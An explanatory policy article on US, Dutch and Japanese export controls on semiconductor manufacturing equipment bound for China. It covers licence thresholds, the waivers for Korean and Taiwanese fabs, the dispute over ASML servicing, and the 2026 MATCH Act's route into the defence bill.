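Suppose that in September 2023 a Chinese-owned company orders an American etching tool, an ASML immersion scanner and a Tokyo Electron coating tool for DUV lithography. The company has no military ties and isn't on the Entity List, and the etching tool isn't one of the 11 types on the American list.

If the company wants the tools for a 28-nanometre logic factory, the American tool needs no licence, because BIS's threshold for logic chips is 16 nanometres. The coating tool doesn't need one either, because Japan lists only the EUV kind. An NXT:1980i scanner can be shipped without a Dutch licence, but an NXT:2000i needs one even though the factory will make older chips. The Dutch government considers the factory only when deciding whether to grant the licence.

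If the company wants the same machines for 14-nanometre chips, the seller of the etching tool must now apply to BIS, which will presume denial. Under the Dutch and Japanese rules, the coating tool and the NXT:1980i still need no licence, and the NXT:2000i still needs one. An immersion scanner from Nikon would have needed a Japanese licence for either factory.

BIS soon closed part of this gap itself. American controls normally exempt a foreign-made machine if its American content is below a set share. In *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), BIS cut that share to zero for one class of scanner from November 17, so a single American part could bring the machine under US rules. After talks with American officials, ASML confirmed that the new rules restricted some of its older immersion machines at a limited number of advanced factories. The 14-nanometre factory now needed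 an American licence for its NXT:1980i, but the 28-nanometre factory still did not. The Dutch government took over licensing for that model in September 2024, according to ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024).

The same American rule added tools to the list and extended the licence requirements beyond China and Macau to 21 other countries under US arms embargoes, the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2023) noted.

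### Chinese purchases before the rules took effect

Chinese chipmakers had 16 weeks between the announcement of Japan's rules and their start date, and 25 weeks for the Dutch rules. Schreinemacher defended the notice period as time for companies to adapt, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023).

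Chinese imports of chip tools rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same months of 2023, according to a Financial Times analysis of customs data. CSIS cited the analysis as evidence that the delay had allowed "a massive stockpiling effort". Most of the machines came from the Netherlands and Japan, which fits that explanation. But the totals include tools that neither country was about to restrict, so they can't show how many of the imported machines were about to be restricted.

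Chinese companies also had reasons to stockpile that were unrelated to these two dates. Domestic suppliers sold only about 10 to 15 percent of the equipment that factories in China bought in 2023, and Washington had said it would update its controls every year. In July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and ASM told investors that Chinese customers were struggling to "digest" what they had bought, which CSIS took to mean that many machines were still waiting to be installed. A month later, an executive at Lam Research described similar stockpiling. Lam had been under the October 2022 rules from the start, so its customers were not rushing to beat a Dutch or Japanese deadline.

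The delay probably explains part of the jump in mid-2023, and fear of further controls explains why heavy buying continued. An earlier Dutch start date might have made little difference for ASML's newest immersion scanners, because the Dutch government licensed shipments to China for the rest of 2023.

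## Disputes over exemptions and the servicing of installed tools

### The South Korean and Taiwanese plants

Some of the largest chip factories in China belong to South Korean and Taiwanese companies, and the October 2022 rules initially applied to them too. Reuters reported that the Biden administration had planned to spare foreign owners such as the South Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix, but the published rules contained no exemption for them. Four days later, officials gave at least two non-Chinese chipmakers one-year exemptions that let them receive restricted goods and services without their suppliers seeking licences.

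Yuka Hayashi reported on June 12, 2023 that Estevez had told an industry gathering the week before that the exemptions would continue, according to a summary of her story in Slashdot's *US To Allow South Korean, Taiwan Chip Makers To Keep Operations*. The companies could therefore keep and expand their Chinese operations. The Daily Caller News Foundation wrote that the Journal relied on several people who had heard the remarks, so the story described a stated intention and not a published rule. The Asia Business Daily's *US Extends Waiver on Semiconductor Export Controls to China for Samsung* said only that the extension would last "for the time being".

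Washington extended the exemptions that October. According to press reports that Nenni relayed in *U.S., in Chip War with China, Extends Some Allowances for Asian Allies*, Samsung and SK Hynix got effectively indefinite waivers, and the Journal expected TSMC to get one more year. The reports also said that important technical upgrades would still be difficult, which made the permission to expand less valuable than it had sounded in June.

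Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, told Fortune (2023) that the controls aimed to limit technology transfer to China, "not to cause issues for foreign firms" operating there. Another analyst in the same article warned that shutting out the foreign plants would send their customers to Chinese competitors and leave Washington with less control over the industry and less knowledge of it.

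The Trump administration took a harder line. Hayashi had left the Journal by June 2025, when it reported that Jeffrey Kessler, Estevez's successor at BIS, had told Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC that he wanted to cancel their exemptions. At the end of August, BIS announced that it would cancel the two South Korean companies' exemptions from December 31. A few days later, TSMC disclosed that its Nanjing plant would lose its exemption too. The Commerce Department said it was closing a "loophole", according to KEYT. It intended to grant licenses for the plants to keep operating, but not to expand capacity or upgrade their technology.

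Analysts worried that BIS might not approve licences quickly enough to avoid disruption, because the plants rely heavily on tools from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. Reuters reported at the end of 2025 that Washington had approved a year's worth of tool shipments to the Samsung and SK Hynix plants. TSMC announced an annual licence for Nanjing soon afterwards. These approvals kept the factories running through 2026, but they replaced an open-ended permission with one that BIS could decline to renew.

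### Why installed machines need their makers

Chinese chipmakers had stocked up on machines before the Dutch and Japanese rules began, and a ban on sales does not affect those already installed in Chinese factories. How long the machines stay useful depends largely on servicing.

An immersion scanner places patterns less accurately as its parts wear and drift. Its laser produces light by sending electric pulses through a chamber of gas, and engineers have to replace the chamber after a limited number of pulses. They also recalibrate the stage that carries the wafer, replace worn optical parts and keep the water under the lens free of bubbles and particles. Between their visits, software maintained by the supplier corrects many small errors.

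A factory's own technicians can do some of this work, so a machine would not stop immediately if its supplier left, but it would probably lose accuracy and spend more time out of use. Production of advanced chips would probably suffer first, because it depends on repeated exposures that line up closely. A factory making older chips could tolerate more drift.

American toolmakers withdrew staff from advanced Chinese factories in October 2022 because of the limits on US persons, but Dutch and Japanese engineers could still work there. The Dutch government could not forbid an engineer's visit, but it could hold up spare parts for repairs because its 2023 regulation also covered parts and software for the listed machines.

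Servicing is also a large business for ASML, which earned about €6.5 billion of its €28.3 billion in 2024 sales from maintaining and upgrading machines installed worldwide.

### The requests of 2024

Bloomberg reported in early March 2024 that the US was pressing the Netherlands to stop ASML from servicing sensitive machines that Chinese customers had bought before the sales limits took effect. The US also wanted Japan to restrict exports of specialised chipmaking chemicals, including resist. Bloomberg's sources said officials in both countries responded coolly and wanted to assess the existing controls before adding more.

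Estevez made the request public later that month at a BIS conference, where Reuters reported him saying that the United States was working out with its allies which components were important enough to stop servicing. He was not seeking to stop work on minor parts that Chinese companies could repair themselves. In April, Reuters reported that he would meet Dutch officials and ASML to discuss the subject.

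In June Estevez travelled to both countries again. Bloomberg reported that he would ask for limits on tools used to make high-bandwidth memory, the stacked DRAM that sits beside AI processors. Reuters reported that Washington also wanted to add 11 Chinese factories to a list of five restricted plants. Neither the Dutch nor the Japanese government announced a ban on servicing in response.

The Dutch government considered a narrower step. Bloomberg reported at the end of August that it would probably not renew some of ASML's licences for servicing and spare parts in China when they expired that December. Prime Minister Dick Schoof said his government would take ASML's economic interests into account. Whatever the Dutch did with those licences did not satisfy Washington, which was still asking for limits on maintenance the following February.

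### The foreign direct product rule as a threat

The United States could also get what it wanted by extending the foreign direct product rule to chip tools. These tools nearly always contain chips, and chipmakers use American software and equipment to make most chips, so the rule could apply to almost any machine that ASML or Tokyo Electron built.

Bloomberg reported on July 17, 2024 that American officials had told allies they were considering this if companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron kept giving China access to advanced technology. ASML's shares fell by about 10% that day. The allies had a reason to wait because a presidential election was less than four months away and the next administration might want a different policy.

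The threat soon weakened. At the end of July, Reuters reported that BIS was drafting an extension of the rule that would exempt shipments from Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, sparing the two companies named in the original threat.

Tighter restrictions risked Chinese retaliation against other Japanese industries, as well as lost tool sales. Bloomberg reported in September that senior Chinese officials had repeatedly warned Tokyo of severe economic retaliation if it further restricted the sale and servicing of chip tools. Toyota had privately told Japanese officials that Beijing might cut off minerals that carmakers need.

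The rules BIS issued on December 2, 2024 added 24 types of chip tool and three types of software to the controls, and placed about 140 more companies on the Entity List. They also extended the foreign direct product rule to listed types of tool bound for China, and to a wider range of goods bound for certain Chinese companies on the Entity List. Both provisions cover a foreign-made machine if it contains a chip made with American technology.

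The rules exempted exports from 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands but not South Korea. They therefore applied mainly to tools from places such as Malaysia, Singapore, Taiwan, Israel and South Korea. American toolmakers have factories in several of these places, so part of the new burden fell on their foreign production. BIS had established its authority over foreign-made tools but chose not to use it on Japan and the Netherlands, the two countries whose tools mattered most.

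China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States the next day. It did not extend the ban to Japan, which suggests that the exemption spared Tokyo some of the retaliation it feared. No one can know what Beijing would have done if Japan had agreed to Washington's requests.

### Talks under Trump and new allied controls

The dispute over servicing continued after the change of president. In February 2025 Bloomberg reported that Trump administration officials had met Japanese and Dutch counterparts to discuss stopping Tokyo Electron and ASML engineers from maintaining tools in China. The request closely resembled the one Estevez had made a year earlier.

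Both allies kept adding items to their own lists. The Dutch government announced in January 2025 that certain measuring and inspection machines would need a licence from April 1. Japan proposed about a dozen additions the same month, some for advanced chips and quantum computing, and brought them into force in May. Neither set of additions stopped engineers from working in Chinese factories.

### The MATCH Act

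Members of Congress then tried to take the choice away from the Commerce Department. On April 2, 2026, Senators Andy Kim, a Democrat, and Pete Ricketts, a Republican, announced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. According to *Senators Kim and Ricketts Introduce MATCH Act* (2026), from Kim's office, the bill would keep adversaries from buying "chokepoint" tools, which they cannot build themselves, from the United States or its partners. It would also stop the servicing of such tools.

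The U.S. House draft of the *MATCH Act* (2026) would place countrywide controls on the most important tools, covering every factory in China. It would also impose comprehensive restrictions on particular factories, where allied governments would have to require licences for servicing and normally deny them.

The countrywide controls address a complaint from Ricketts. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, he said that American controls had become a patchwork of restrictions on named companies, which Beijing "easily bypasses using front companies". A control on the machine itself is harder to evade this way because it applies regardless of the buyer's name. The Dutch and Japanese lists already control machines, though their governments can still approve sales.

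If allies could not "demonstrate progress" within 150 days, the bill would require the Commerce Department to impose the controls itself through the foreign direct product rule, according to *Goodlander Helps Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from Representative Goodlander's office. A government that had banned only some servicing might pass or fail that test, depending on the final wording. Still, the bill goes well beyond the 2024 threat, which officials could withdraw and largely did.

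#### The case for equal rules

Ricketts also argued that American restrictions on chip tools are stricter than those of close allies, which "puts American companies last". Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA had made a similar case. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that they had told officials the existing policy was hurting them without slowing China as much as Washington had hoped.

The best evidence for this view concerns backfilling. In October 2025 Reuters reported that an investigation by the House select committee on China had found that Chinese companies bought $38 billion of equipment from the five leading American, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers in 2024, 66 percent more than in 2022. The committee said that differences between the three countries' rules had let foreign toolmakers sell to some Chinese companies that American toolmakers could not supply.

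The total is weaker evidence than the finding about particular customers because it includes legal American sales and many tools for older chips. Most of it may have nothing to do with backfilling. But Estevez said in 2022 that he wanted to prevent foreign sales to customers that American firms must refuse.

#### The allies' objections

The Dutch foreign ministry objected mainly to the bill's reach beyond American borders. It told Politico that extraterritorial measures were "unacceptable between partners", according to Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026). IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) also listed the economic risk to ASML among the government's reasons. The European Union's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said allies should settle export controls through discussion rather than impose them on one another,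 according to 葉's *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (2026).

The objection is about who decides, so The Hague could still restrict servicing itself. The Dutch government has restricted ASML several times under its own law. But the American request for a servicing ban had been pending for more than two years by then, which helps explain why Congress lost patience with discussion.

China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, and the company expected about 20 percent in 2026. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) put the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. JPMorgan estimated that the proposed controls would cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 percent, 葉 reported. If China's share stayed near 20 percent, ASML would lose about half of its Chinese business. Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon would face similar pressure.

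ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued in October 2026 that limiting sales would only push Chinese rivals to build their own tools faster. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but his argument is plausible because a Chinese factory that cannot buy or repair a foreign machine has more reason to buy an inferior domestic one. The argument is stronger against restricting older tools, which Chinese companies are closest to making, than against restricting immersion scanners. Beijing was already funding a domestic lithography industry before any of these bills and would probably continue if Congress dropped them.

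### The 2027 defence bill

Supporters of the MATCH Act chose to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. A bill on chip tools might stall by itself, but few members want to vote against the whole defence package. Beijing denounced the plan in July 2026 as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

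Support for the MATCH Act grew in November after allegations linked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to a businesswoman whom American authorities suspected of spying for China. House Speaker Mike Johnson said there was a growing consensus on limiting chip exports, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). The scandal had nothing to do with ASML or Tokyo Electron, but it helped the MATCH Act because supporters were promoting the act together with bills on AI chips.

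Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled his support for the chip measures on December 3, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His approval was the last that congressional leaders needed to include three bills, including the MATCH Act, in the defense bill, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

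Faisal reported that negotiators had by then softened the servicing clause. The earlier version had banned companies from servicing restricted tools in China, but the new one would let the Dutch company ASML and others do so with American permission. How much this helps them depends on how BIS would judge the applications. A presumption of denial would be close to a ban, while case-by-case review could let much of the work continue.

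Hayashi reported on December 5 that, when the EU raised its concerns, the White House answered that Congress was acting on its own initiative, according to a senior European official. Congress aimed to hold its final vote on the package before its year-end recess. If Trump signed the bill in December with the deadline unchanged, the Dutch and Japanese governments would have until May 2027 to act.
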